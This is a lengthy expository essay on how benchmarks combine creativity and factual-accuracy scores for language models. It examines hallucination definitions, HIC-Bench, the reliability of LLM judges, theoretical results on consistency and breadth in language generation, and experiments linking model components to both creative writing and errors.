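# Scoring language models on creativity and factual accuracy together: how the weights decide the ranking

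## What these scores try to measure

Most tests of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, measure one thing, such as how often a model gets facts wrong or how original its stories are. A smaller group of tests combines two such measurements into one score. These tests add points for new ideas, including ideas that go beyond established fact, and subtract points for errors. How the models rank depends on how many points novelty adds and how many an error subtracts.

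Suppose a user asks for a new way to cut urban traffic and gets three answers. A grader gives each answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for accuracy and one for novelty.

| Answer | Accuracy | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Toll: charge drivers a fee to enter the city centre at rush hour. | 5 | 1 |
| Auction: sell departure times the night before, and set the traffic lights to suit the buyers. This removes a tenth of rush-hour cars. | 4 | 4 |
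| Blue paint: paint the roads blue. Copenhagen did so in 2019 and halved its traffic. | 1 | 5 |

The toll is sound, and several cities already have one. The auction is speculative, but a city could try it. The Copenhagen story is made up. Ranking by accuracy puts the toll first and the blue paint last, and ranking by novelty reverses the order. The auction comes first in neither ranking, although most people who wanted a new idea would choose it.

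### The terms

A hallucination is content that a model presents as true or supported when it is false or has no support. The Copenhagen story is a clear case. The auction's "tenth of rush-hour cars" is a milder one. Nobody has measured that figure, but the answer includes it without marking it as a guess. A story in which dragons drive the buses is not a hallucination if the user asked for a story. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy for systems that detect hallucinations, likewise excludes artistic and creative fiction from its class of fabricated facts.

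Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers from five major conferences that had "hallucination" in their titles, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three thought that researchers should distinguish confident mistakes from answers such as "I don't know", and four had done so in their own work. Two papers can therefore count different things when they report error rates for the same model.

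A plain error rate also counts all errors equally. Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of software that summarises a doctor's consultation. Wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting may lead to the wrong care, while the same mistake about the patient's wife would probably have no effect. A system with more errors can be the better one if fewer of them do damage.

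Factuality is agreement with established facts about the world, and faithfulness is agreement with the source or instructions the user gave the model. An answer can be factual without being faithful, or faithful without being factual. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has read a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address, which is factual but unfaithful to the passage. The paper also describes a summary that is unfaithful because it has a company beating analysts' forecasts when, according to the article, the company missed them. In another example, a model makes a factual error by naming Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won.

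Liu and colleagues want anyone who measures hallucination to state what counts as the truth for the task, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim in an answer is then judged true, false or unknown, and only a false claim makes the answer a hallucination. The "unknown" category matters for new ideas because an untried proposal consists largely of unknown claims. Under their rule, the auction's tenth is unknown and loses no marks. Under the broader definition above, it counts as a hallucination because the model asserts it without support. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define hallucination differently again. They separate it from factuality and ask whether an answer departs from the user's input or from the model's training data. The choice of definition can therefore raise or lower the inventive answer's score before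 anyone has chosen a weight.

Creativity is novelty combined with value or fitness for the task. The auction has some of both, but the blue paint is only novel, so a grader who followed this definition would not call it creative, however high its novelty mark. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) gives two standard versions of the definition: original and effective, or novel, surprising and valuable. Both cover only the finished product. Definitions that also include how the work was made, and who made it, can lead to the opposite conclusion about whether a machine is creative at all. Scores that rank models are based on the text and don't address that disagreement.

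A composite score is one number computed from several measurements. The simplest one for the traffic answers is the average of the two marks, which gives the auction 4 and the other two answers 3 each. If novelty counts for 90% of the score, the blue paint wins with 4.6. If novelty counts for 10%, the toll wins with 4.6. Each answer comes first under one of these three weightings, although the marks stay the same.

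### Who gives the marks

Novelty cannot be checked against an answer key or a database, as accuracy often can, and human experts are slow and expensive. Researchers therefore increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the outputs of other models. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, cites Zheng and colleagues (2023), who used two tests, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, to show that LLM verdicts could stand in for human preferences. The survey cautions that such judges approximate what people prefer and do not replace expert judgment.

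*Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with HIC-Bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). One of the benchmark's 100 tasks asks for a novel transportation technology that uses quantum levitation and superconductivity to reduce congestion in cities. A model writes an answer of at most 70 tokens (words or parts of words). The question and answer then go into a fixed prompt, which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 receive separately.

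HIC-Bench prompts two judges to be highly critical and to rate originality, feasibility and value from 1 to 5, with a description of each score. For originality, 1 means common knowledge and 5 means a breakthrough with no direct precedent. An answer that only combines existing concepts, without a new mechanism, can score at most 3. The judges must also answer yes or no under the heading "Hallucination". They answer yes for false claims, breaches of scientific principle and answers that miss the question. HIC-Bench then averages the two judges' scores.

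One answer to the levitation task proposed grids in the road surface over which cars with superconducting plates would hover. This counted as an "intelligent hallucination", the benchmark's label for an output that is highly original, valuable and at least moderately feasible. Another answer recommended working with local governments on regulation and land use. Nothing in it is obviously false, but it counted as a "defective hallucination" because it ignores the task. The label is thus broad enough to include a failure of faithfulness that many readers would not call a hallucination.

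Yang and colleagues had human reviewers go over 600 answers in artificial intelligence, one of the benchmark's ten fields. The reviewers classed 13.0% as intelligent hallucinations and 4.2% as defective ones, while the judges classed 14.8% and 3.8%. For the intelligent class, the paper reports that the judges had a precision of 85.4% (the share of their picks that the reviewers shared) and a recall of 87.4% (the share of the reviewers' picks that they found). These figures are inconsistent. The percentages work out at 78 picks by the reviewers and 89 by the judges. A precision of 85.4% means that 76 picks were common to both, so the recall should be 76 out of 78, or 97.4%. The 87.4% is probably a misprint. If so, the judges found almost all of the reviewers' picks and applied the label somewhat more freely than the reviewers did.

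LLM judges have done worse in other tests. Tutone and colleagues collected human ratings of 100 short stories by people and 100 by five LLMs, then had an LLM judge rate the same stories. People found the two groups about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The judge gave every LLM story a 5, so its scores can't be used to rank the models. The study used a single open-source judge, and stronger ones may well do better. A milder form of this problem seems common. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that LLM ratings of research ideas cluster in the upper middle of the scale, while experts give weak ideas low scores.

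The wording of the prompt also affects the results, in ways that are hard to predict. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) removed a warning against crediting trivial contributions, similar to the one in HIC-Bench, from a judge's instructions. On ideas from human-written papers, GPT-5.4 then scored 10 points higher at telling novel from not novel, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost 7 points lower. This was pointwise judging, where the judge sees one idea at a time. Pairwise judging, where the judge picks the more novel of two ideas, was even more sensitive to the prompt. Telling the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs.

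LLM judges may also favour ideas written by LLMs over those written by people. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports that human experts preferred research questions taken from human authors' work, while LLM judges preferred those written by GPT-5.5.

The newest LLM judges look better. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, including novelty. The scores from GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' at 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, while the experts correlated with one another at 0.57. The correlation for a weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was 0.43. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result. Its judge differed from individual experts by 1.70 points on average, and the experts differed from each other by 1.73. A good LLM judge now agrees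 with experts about as well as another expert would. But experts who correlate at 0.57 will often disagree about which of two ideas is better, so the novelty half of a composite score is imprecise.

### How hallucination came to be worth points

Weighing hallucinations against creativity makes sense only if some hallucinations have value, a view that spread in 2023 and 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicized it by linking the hallucinations of GPT models to their creativity. Oliver Bown responded in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong* that people are rather good at being creative without getting their facts wrong.

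Minhyeok Lee expressed the idea mathematically in a 2023 paper on hallucination and creativity in GPT models. These models write by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Lee measured creativity by how evenly those probabilities are spread, using the entropy of the distribution divided by the highest entropy possible. A model that is certain of the next token scores 0, and one for which every token is equally likely scores 1. Lee tied hallucination to the same uncertainty, defining it through improbable tokens that lead the text away from its context and from the real world. A parameter called alpha sets how much prediction error weighs relative to creativity. In Lee's example, a storytelling model with a high alpha writes plausible text that may lack originality, and one with a low alpha writes more original text with more hallucinations.

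Lee's 2023 measure already included a weight, alpha, and the problem of how to set it. Lee conjectured that a best alpha exists but did not say what it is. Lee also assumed that hallucination can enhance creativity, so the mathematics is not evidence for that claim. The measure doesn't account for the value of the output, so a model that picked its words entirely at random would get the top score for creativity.

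Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*, cited Lee's analysis and asked whether hallucinations might contain creativity. They noted that astronomers first dismissed the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun as a factual error, and that Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident. Neither case shows that stating falsehoods produces discoveries. Copernicus had arguments for his model, which turned out to be closer to the truth than its rival, and Fleming saw something real in a dish. The survey's examples also leave out the many rejected ideas that were wrong. Its more lasting suggestion was to split the work into a divergent phase, which generates many ideas, and a convergent phase, which tests and refines them.

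In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) compared the narrativity of hallucinated and truthful replies, meaning how much they read like stories. They took three dialogue datasets in which earlier researchers had marked the hallucinated replies, and used a trained classifier to score each reply from 0 to 1. Hallucinated replies scored higher in all three: 0.620 against 0.518 for truthful ones in FaithDial, 0.658 against 0.561 in BEGIN, and 0.655 against 0.638 in HaluEval. But people wrote the FaithDial replies, and BEGIN mixes human and machine text. In HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote all the hallucinated replies, the gap is only 0.017. A reply can also read like a story without being creative, and Sui and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested whether users benefit.

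This was weak support for the claim that hallucinations are valuable, but enough to make it worth testing, and HIC-Bench followed at the end of 2025. HIC-Bench added a composite, the Intelligent-Fidelity Score, which awards points for intelligent hallucinations and lets the user set the weights, with more on novelty for creative writing and more on accuracy for medicine. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, place all three studies in one line of research and take their own position in the dispute over whether more creativity has to mean more error.

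That advice is sensible, but it doesn't say how much error a new idea is worth. An LLM judge can rate the auction as original, and a fact-checker can establish that Copenhagen never painted its roads blue. Neither can tell a city planner how many false answers like the one about Copenhagen to accept for one good idea like the auction. That leaves open who should decide, and on what grounds.

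## When a non-factual answer counts as valuable

Deciding how much error to accept for a good idea requires first deciding which non-factual answers contain a good idea. Researchers have proposed three criteria. HIC-Bench uses the scores that judges give the idea. In *Valuable Hallucinations* (Chen and Wang, 2025), the criterion is whether the claim could come true. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), it is whether the user's request permitted the invention.

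### Three definitions

HIC-Bench classifies an answer as an intelligent hallucination if it scores at least 4 out of 5 for originality, at least 4 for value and at least 3 for feasibility. A 4 for originality means a highly novel approach with little research behind it, a 4 for value means a significant improvement on current methods, and a 3 for feasibility means that the idea would work under specific assumptions. Yang and colleagues describe intelligent hallucinations as plausibly reasoned but out of line with reality, yet none of these criteria tests whether an answer is out of line with reality. HIC-Bench can therefore classify a sound proposal with no false statements as a hallucination.

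Feasibility is the closest criterion to a check on truth, because the judges give a 1 to ideas that break fundamental scientific principles. But they score the idea as a whole, and an answer can propose a workable device while misstating a melting point or citing a paper that doesn't exist.

Yang and colleagues' rule for intelligent hallucinations doesn't use the judges' yes or no on hallucination. Combining that judgment with the three marks could have separated good ideas that are free of error from good ideas that contain one. The omission affects their procedure for improving prompts, which shows models a good answer to imitate and a bad one to avoid. The procedure picks the good example by the three marks and the bad example, independently, by the yes or no, so the same answer can serve as both.

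Yang and colleagues give four examples of intelligent hallucinations: the hovering cars, a fabric that stores electricity, a drug to steady the brain's signals between sleep and waking, and a more precise way to measure a vehicle's orientation. The reviewer called each answer a hallucination because current technology can't fully deliver it. That is true of most proposals for new technology, which is what the tasks asked for. If a hallucination is a false or unsupported claim that a model presents as true, these answers are hallucinations only to the extent that they overstate what is achievable.

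The benchmark defines a defective hallucination as an answer that has factual errors, contradictions or severe breaches of scientific principle, and no innovation or practical use. The two printed examples have a different fault. One is the advice about local government and land use. The other responded to a task that asked for a robot control system based on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. It suggested teaching robots to recognize human emotions, which is reasonable but not what the task asked for.

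Chen and Wang define value in terms of propositions instead of marks. They call a hallucination valuable if it is a "realizable non-realistic proposition", one that is not true now but could become true. In their notation, p is the set of propositions that hold in reality and q is the set that people could realize. Valuable hallucinations are the propositions in q but not in p. For example, they count plans for a building that does not exist as valuable if builders could put it up.

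The definition suits buildings better than it suits statements about the present, such as the paper's main worked example. Chen and Wang invented a "CCCC formula" and asked ChatGLM, a Chinese language model, to explain its use. The answer gave the letters' typical meanings in chemistry as concentration, composition, cross-interaction and curvature, and described how such formulas predict the behaviour of liquid mixtures. Chen and Wang acknowledge that the answer is fabricated and contains no new theory, but they count it as valuable because it is coherent and might inspire someone.

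It is hard to see what realizing this claim would involve. Chemists could make the claim about the letters true by adopting the name, but almost any false claim about what people call things could be made true that way. The answer is also less coherent than Chen and Wang thought. They saw no apparent theoretical errors in it, but NRTL is a real method for predicting how liquids mix, and the model's equation for it is not the NRTL equation and, as the model defines the symbols, adds an energy to a pure number.

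Chen and Wang count the CCCC answer as a valuable hallucination, but HIC-Bench would very probably label it defective. They describe the answer as a combination of familiar concepts, so it can't score above 3 for originality on HIC-Bench, and its formula is made up.

Chen and Wang also tried to increase the share of valuable hallucinations. They put 450 questions from the HalluQA dataset to Qwen2.5, first plainly and then with instructions to describe its reasoning, state its confidence and cite evidence. Hallucinated answers fell from 124 to 101, and the valuable share rose from 6.45% to 7.92%. The number of valuable hallucinations was 8 both times, so the share rose only because there were fewer worthless ones. Chen and Wang present the higher share as a success. The new prompt did make the model more accurate, but there is no sign that it made the model more inventive.

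The third definition is licensed novelty, or invention that the prompt permits. Tang and colleagues use it in Whiteboard, a benchmark that scores imagination and hallucination in the same answer. Suppose a prompt lists the tools in a room and asks for a way to stop a leak. Using a listed tool in an odd way is licensed, but using an unlisted one is not, however clever the idea. Tang and colleagues object that most creativity tests measure only how far an answer departs from common ones. On such tests, a feasible improvised repair gets the same credit as computer code that calls a nonexistent function.

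Whether unsupported content is acceptable depends on the request, and it seems a scorer can't exempt any type of hallucination outright. Two annotators rated 6,640 answers for Whiteboard and judged about a fifth of the unsupported content acceptable. The rate stayed between 18.7% and 22.8% for all ten types of hallucination, from invented details to false citations, and differences that small could easily be chance. But Whiteboard often gives the model a fixed set of facts and asks it to use only those, so the annotators had little reason to be lenient. The rate would probably be much higher for freely invented fiction.

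### Five hard cases

The plan to auction departure times includes an unmeasured claim that it would remove a tenth of rush-hour cars. The table tests each definition on five versions of the plan.

| Case | HIC-Bench | Realizable proposition | Licensed novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer offers the tenth as a guess | Intelligent, if the marks are high enough | Valuable | Licensed |
| The answer states the tenth as fact | The same | Valuable | Plan licensed, figure not |
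| The answer cites a trial that never took place | Can be intelligent even if the judges spot the fake | Plan valuable, trial not | Plan licensed, trial not |
| The auction, or a dragon, appears in a requested story | Dragon fails on feasibility | Auction valuable, dragon not | Both licensed |
| Experts reject the figure, and a later trial confirms it | Depends on what the judges believe at the time | Only hindsight can tell | Figure not licensed when written |

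HIC-Bench's rule and Chen and Wang's definition treat "this might remove a tenth of the cars" and "this removes a tenth of the cars" as the same, but the difference matters to a city planner who is about to put the figure in a budget. HIC-Bench's standard prompt may even discourage the more honest wording. It requests novel ideas in at most 70 tokens, without "unsupported speculation" or vague statements, and the judges have instructions to mark vague answers down. A model that uses ten of those tokens on a caveat gets no credit for it.

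Now suppose the answer supports the auction with a 2021 trial in Lisbon that never took place. HIC-Bench's judges should mark the trial as a hallucination, but the plan can still earn the "intelligent" label. Chen and Wang's definition works here if the scorer splits the answer into its claims, because someone could still hold the auction but can't make the claim about a 2021 trial true. Chen and Wang did not split the CCCC answer this way. If they had, they would have had to reject its claim that chemists already use the formula. Licensed novelty excludes the trial, because a request for ideas doesn't permit invented evidence. A fake source is also worse than a missing caveat, because it gives the reader a reason not to check.

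The definitions differ most clearly on fiction. In a story, a mayor who auctions departure times and a dragon who drives the night bus are equally legitimate. Only the mayor fits Chen and Wang's definition. HIC-Bench's judges would have to give the dragon a 1 for feasibility and mark it as made up. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark neglects literary writing. They also suggest raising the novelty weight for creative writing, but no weight would raise the dragon's score, because the dragon has already failed the test for the component that the weight multiplies.

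A claim that later turns out to be true is the hardest of the five cases to judge. If the auction does remove a tenth of the cars, the model was right, but when it answered it had no more support for the figure than if it had been wrong. A user who has to act today should give the figure the same weight either way, but someone comparing models as sources of ideas may reasonably credit the one whose guesses come true.

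An answer can't get that credit until the evidence arrives, but sometimes it arrives soon. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 3,000 research proposals based on 30 recent papers. They found 407 proposals, about one in seven, with at least one contribution that appeared in papers published after March 2026 and none that appeared in earlier ones. They kept 400 of these as a test set and audited seven existing novelty checks, the filters that automated research systems use to discard unoriginal ideas. The checks that rejected the most unoriginal work also tended to reject the most ideas that researchers went on to publish. Publication doesn't prove that an idea works, and a language model matched the proposals to the papers. Still, the result suggests that a strict judge will reject some answers that people would later consider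 valuable.

### Value in the content, error in the assertion

In these cases, an answer is valuable because of its content, but it counts as a hallucination mostly because of how the model asserts it. The auction idea would be just as useful to the planner if the model had added a caveat and left out the false certainty and the fake trial, so its value doesn't come from being a hallucination.

Kim and colleagues also treat assertion as the dividing line. They reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, which give the reader no cue to check, and they count an answer as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty. An answer that says "I am not sure, but maybe" is therefore not a hallucination, even if the rest is wrong. But their definition needs a correct answer to compare with, and an untried proposal has none. Under this definition, a proposal labelled as a guess is not a hallucination,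 but the definition can't settle whether an unlabelled one is.

Software that detects hallucinations often fails to make this distinction. Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, using two models. The detection methods flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors. A composite score that took its error rate from such a detector could penalize a model that marks its guesses as uncertain but not one that states them as fact.

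One objection is that caveats are worthless if models add them at random, which may well happen. In Chen and Wang's experiment, the model had to state its confidence in each answer, and the correlation between that confidence and the answer's quality, on a scale from worthless hallucination to no hallucination, was 0.009, which is practically zero. The experiment tested one older model on questions that were often deliberately misleading. Still, the result means that a scorer should reward a caveat only where the claim needs one.

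Another objection is that a model may have to be less strict about accuracy to come up with the idea. If so, hallucination would be a drawback of producing good ideas, but still not what makes them good. Chen and Wang's training proposal fits this view. They suggest that human raters rank answers without hallucinations first, valuable hallucinations second, and other hallucinations last. HIC-Bench's composite, at its default weights, instead scores an intelligent hallucination above a neutral, error-free answer.

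### How reliable the labels are

A good definition is of little use if judges can't apply it consistently. The human review of HIC-Bench is mildly reassuring. The 600 answers in artificial intelligence came from six models, which each gave ten answers to each of ten tasks. The average marks were close: for originality, the reviewers gave 2.87 and the LLM judges 2.91. For defective hallucinations, Yang and colleagues report a precision of 95.7% and a recall of 88.0%. Unlike the recall for intelligent hallucinations, these figures fit the published percentages: the judges picked 23 answers, the reviewers picked 25, and both picked the same 22.

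But with a sample of only 25, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. The other nine fields had no such count, and they include quantum physics and communications technology, where the benchmark's most error-prone model did especially badly. Yang and colleagues list the lack of a full comparison between experts and LLM judges as a limitation.

The two judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, were also among the six models ranked. Averaging their scores halves any bias a judge has towards its own answers but does not remove it. Two other ranked models are closely related to the judges. GPT-4o mini is a smaller version of GPT-4o, and DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base as V3. Only the two Qwen models were unrelated to either judge. Any favouritism can't have been crude, since GPT-4o mini got the fewest intelligent hallucinations of the six. Using outside judges would have settled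 the question at little expense.

A larger worry is that LLM judges are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Sternlicht and colleagues measured this with papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They used peer reviews as evidence of novelty, counting a paper as novel if the conference accepted it, its ratings were in the top tenth for its area, most reviewers praised its originality and none disputed it. There were 154 of these, and 145 papers at the opposite extreme. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 154 ideas from only the name of a research area, and assumed that each was less novel than the human paper they paired it with. Six models then acted as judges. Each gave six verdicts per pair, three in each order of presentation, and its majority verdict counted.

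With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 chose the human idea over the generated one in 77.9% of the pairs. Sternlicht and colleagues then tried two shorter prompts. In one, they told the model that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and it chose the human idea in 93.5% of the pairs. In the other, they asked only which idea was novel, and it chose the human idea in 40.9%. The model's choice differed between these two prompts on 55.8% of the pairs.

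Some of the generated ideas may have been more novel than the researchers assumed. To check, they gave a computer science professor 30 pairs without saying who had written which idea. In 25 of the pairs, Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate judge, had failed to pick the human idea. The professor picked it in all 30. This is only one person's opinion, but the finding that judges are unstable doesn't depend on it, because a judge that gives two different verdicts on the same pair must be wrong at least once.

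The most relevant result for rankings comes from a test where the judges compared ideas from two models, with no human papers involved. Changing the prompt changed between 13.0% and 56.5% of a judge's verdicts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared its own ideas with those of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, Opus won 38.3% of the pairs under one prompt and 66.9% under another, not counting ties as wins. With the GPT judges, the stronger model's share of wins moved by at most 7.1 points.

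The usual remedies helped little. Giving the judges related papers to read improved their accuracy in some cases, by 16 points at most, and reduced it in others. One judge correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel, but after reading a paper on each concept, it called the idea a direct combination of known parts. Two purpose-built novelty checkers did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt, which cost up to 32 times less.

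Nobody has run this test on HIC-Bench, whose judges are older and mark on a scale instead of choosing between two ideas. But its rule looks vulnerable because an answer needs a 4 for originality to count as intelligent, so how a judge interprets the cap on mere combinations can decide whether the answer is labeled intelligent.

Replacing the LLM judge with a mechanical measure would probably make things worse, at least for creative writing. One common measure, n-gram novelty, is based on word sequences that don't occur in the model's training data. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 8,618 annotations by expert writers. The experts judged about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty to be not creative. Ratings by LLM judges matched the experts' preferences better.

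Judging an answer claim by claim looks more promising. Liu, Zhao and colleagues built a checker, ClaimNov, that splits a proposal into its contributions, searches for earlier work on each and gives the findings to an LLM judge. They tested it on 95 published papers, each disguised as a new proposal in four versions. ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 versions, and only 1.5% of the ideas that others later published. Without the claim-by-claim findings, the LLM judge rejected 11.8% of those ideas. The same model wrote the ideas and gave the final verdicts, so ClaimNov may do worse in an independent test. ClaimNov checks only novelty, but a similar split would let a scorer credit the auction and still deduct points for the trial in Lisbon.

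## Whether creativity and accuracy conflict

Suppose a fourth answer to the traffic question suggests adding a bus lane, and scores 4 for accuracy and 1 for novelty. The auction answer scored 4 for both, so no weighting can put the bus lane ahead of it. This is called dominance, which means that one answer or model is at least as good as another on every component and better on at least one.

Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if one is more creative and the other more accurate. How often that is the case depends on whether creativity and accuracy conflict. If the more creative of two models always made more errors, changing the weights could reverse the order of any pair. If the more creative model always made fewer errors, changing the weights would not reverse any pair. If the two qualities were unrelated, changing the weights could reverse about half of the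 pairs.

### The argument from the theory of language generation

It is easy to avoid hallucination, or to cover everything true, if nothing else matters. As *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) points out, a generator that only repeats its training examples never hallucinates, and one that can output anything at all leaves nothing out. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a model can do both. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

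1. A set of strings of text, K, contains everything that is correct. Anything outside K is a hallucination.
2. The model starts with a list of candidate sets, possibly endless, and K is one of them. It learns from random examples, all of which come from K.
3. The model is consistent if, as the examples accumulate, the chance that it can output anything outside K, or anything copied from the examples, falls to zero.
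4. The model has breadth if the chance that it can output every unseen string in K rises to one. A model without breadth suffers from mode collapse, which means that it keeps to a narrow part of K.
5. A model with both properties has a range that matches K exactly, so it has in effect worked out which candidate K is. Gold and Angluin showed decades ago that, for most lists of candidates, examples alone can't settle that.

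Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for most lists, no model in a large class can be both consistent and broad. This class includes models that write by predicting the next token.

For example, suppose K is either all the whole numbers, or all the even numbers plus the odd numbers up to some limit. A model has seen many even numbers, and odd numbers up to 99. If the limit is 99, outputting 101 is a hallucination, but if K is all the whole numbers, a model that never outputs 101 lacks breadth. More examples don't help, because the limit could always be the largest odd number seen so far. The model can avoid hallucinating by producing only even numbers, but then it may miss half of K.

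The safe model also shows why the theorem has little bearing on creativity. It can keep producing new, correct numbers forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already proved that this is possible for every countable list of candidates, as long as the model doesn't have to cover all of K. Creativity requires output that is new and valuable, which is closer to what the safe model does than to breadth. A novelist who never writes sonnets, for example, can still be original. The theory also has no measure of value, and it treats every claim as either in K or outside it, which leaves no room for untested claims such as the plan to auction departure times.

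The impossibility also depends on the second premise, and it disappears if someone tells the model that 101 is wrong. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with such negative examples, a model can be both consistent and broad for any countable list. They suggest that the feedback models get after their initial training serves as negative examples.

The result also depends on how one defines breadth. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative due to Kleinberg and Wei, who rank the strings by preference and measure what share of the preferred ones the model produces. By this measure, a model that eventually stops hallucinating can still produce half of K. No model can do better, because in the theory an opponent can use up the other half. Ganju and colleagues then add a deadline for each string, earlier for the preferred ones,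 and the conflict returns. For some lists, any model that stops hallucinating completely will at times have produced almost none of the preferred strings on time. A model that is allowed to keep making errors, at a rate that falls towards zero, can reach one half again if the deadlines are not too tight.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* also reports that many definitions of breadth that otherwise differ in difficulty become equally hard to satisfy if a model must eventually stop changing.

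None of this shows how much extra error is needed for a given gain in breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) comes closest. It proves that for every level of breadth and every rate of hallucination, some list of languages allows exactly that combination and nothing stricter. It leaves open when a model can gain breadth by hallucinating at a higher rate.

### The argument from limited capacity

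Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim more directly that creativity and factuality are fundamentally at odds. But their four theorems on hallucination are about unavoidable error rather than a conflict with creativity. In the first, they list all possible models and define the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. Another theorem uses problems that no computer program can solve, and another shows that the number of examples needed to learn unrelated facts grows with the number of facts. *No Free Lunch* uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that a model can't learn to avoid hallucination from its training data alone.

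These results mean that every model can make errors on some possible questions. They would apply even to a model with no creativity, so they don't show that a model with fewer errors must be less creative.

The paper's case for a conflict comes later and does not include a theorem. Models pick each token at random, according to the probabilities they have assigned. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick improbable tokens. If a model gives one token a 90% chance and another 10% at a temperature of 1, the chances become 75% and 25% at a temperature of 2, and about 99% and 1% at a temperature of 0.5. Improbable tokens make the text more original but are also more likely to be false. Mohsin and colleagues therefore argue that whatever raises creativity also raises error.

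Mohsin and colleagues' own distinction between two kinds of uncertainty weakens this argument. An improbable token is likely to be wrong if the model is uncertain because it lacks a fact, but harmless if the model is uncertain because many continuations are equally good, as in a story. They reply that models can't distinguish the two, so any fixed temperature is a compromise. But a user can change the temperature, setting it high to collect ideas and low to check them.

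They also write the conflict as an equation, in which A is accuracy, C is creativity, α is a weight and κ is the model's total capacity:

A + αC = κ

If κ is fixed, any gain in creativity (C) must reduce accuracy (A). Mohsin and colleagues assume this equation without deriving it, so the conflict is also an assumption. Even if the equation is right, it applies to one model at a time, so a model with a larger κ can be both more accurate and more creative than one with a smaller κ.

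Another problem is α, which Mohsin and colleagues say depends on the task, with a low value for medicine and a high one for fiction. Subtracting one version of the equation from the other shows that it can't hold for two values of α at once unless creativity never changes. To make the equation work, α would have to be a fixed property of the model, an exchange rate between creativity and accuracy. Users couldn't choose it the way they choose the weight in a composite score.

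Finally, they argue that a model confined to its training text would never hallucinate and never write anything new. The first claim conflicts with their own estimate that 2–3% of the factual claims in common web collections are demonstrably false. The second is more or less true, but new text doesn't have to be false. The auction plan, for example, might work even if nobody has written it down before.

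### Evidence from changing one model

The theory does not settle whether creativity and accuracy conflict, so the question requires experiments. The best evidence for a conflict comes from Glazer and colleagues, who looked for it inside two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a larger block that processes each token separately. Glazer and colleagues treated every attention head and every quarter of a block as a separate component. They switched a component off by replacing its output with its average output, which removes whatever it contributes to the particular text.

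They did this to one component at a time and measured how much worse the model's stories scored on two tests. In one, the model gets three words and writes a story of up to five sentences that avoids the obvious plot. The score, called surprise, is the average distance in meaning between one sentence and the next. In the other, the model revises a story to meet up to 39 constraints, and GPT-4 judges its creativity. Glazer and colleagues combined the rankings from the two tests and picked the ten components whose loss reduced creativity most.

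Then they switched off each of the ten components while the model answered 2,000 questions from each of two quiz collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They counted any answer that didn't match the accepted one as a hallucination, a broader definition than usual. For comparison, they also switched off 200 components chosen at random. For several of the ten, switching the component off improved accuracy more than switching off almost any of the random ones did. In one case, Llama correctly named the slug-like gangster in Star Wars as Jabba the Hutt, after previously answering Greedo.

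This is good evidence that some parts of these models support creative writing and also cause wrong answers. Because the researchers chose the ten components for their effect on stories, chance would rarely put several of them outside the range seen for random components. But the overlap is partial, since Glazer and colleagues highlight only the components that stood out from the random ones. Some of the corrected answers were also right to begin with. When asked in which decade the New Model Army was created, Qwen first gave 1645, the right year, but the test marked it wrong because the expected answer was "1640s".

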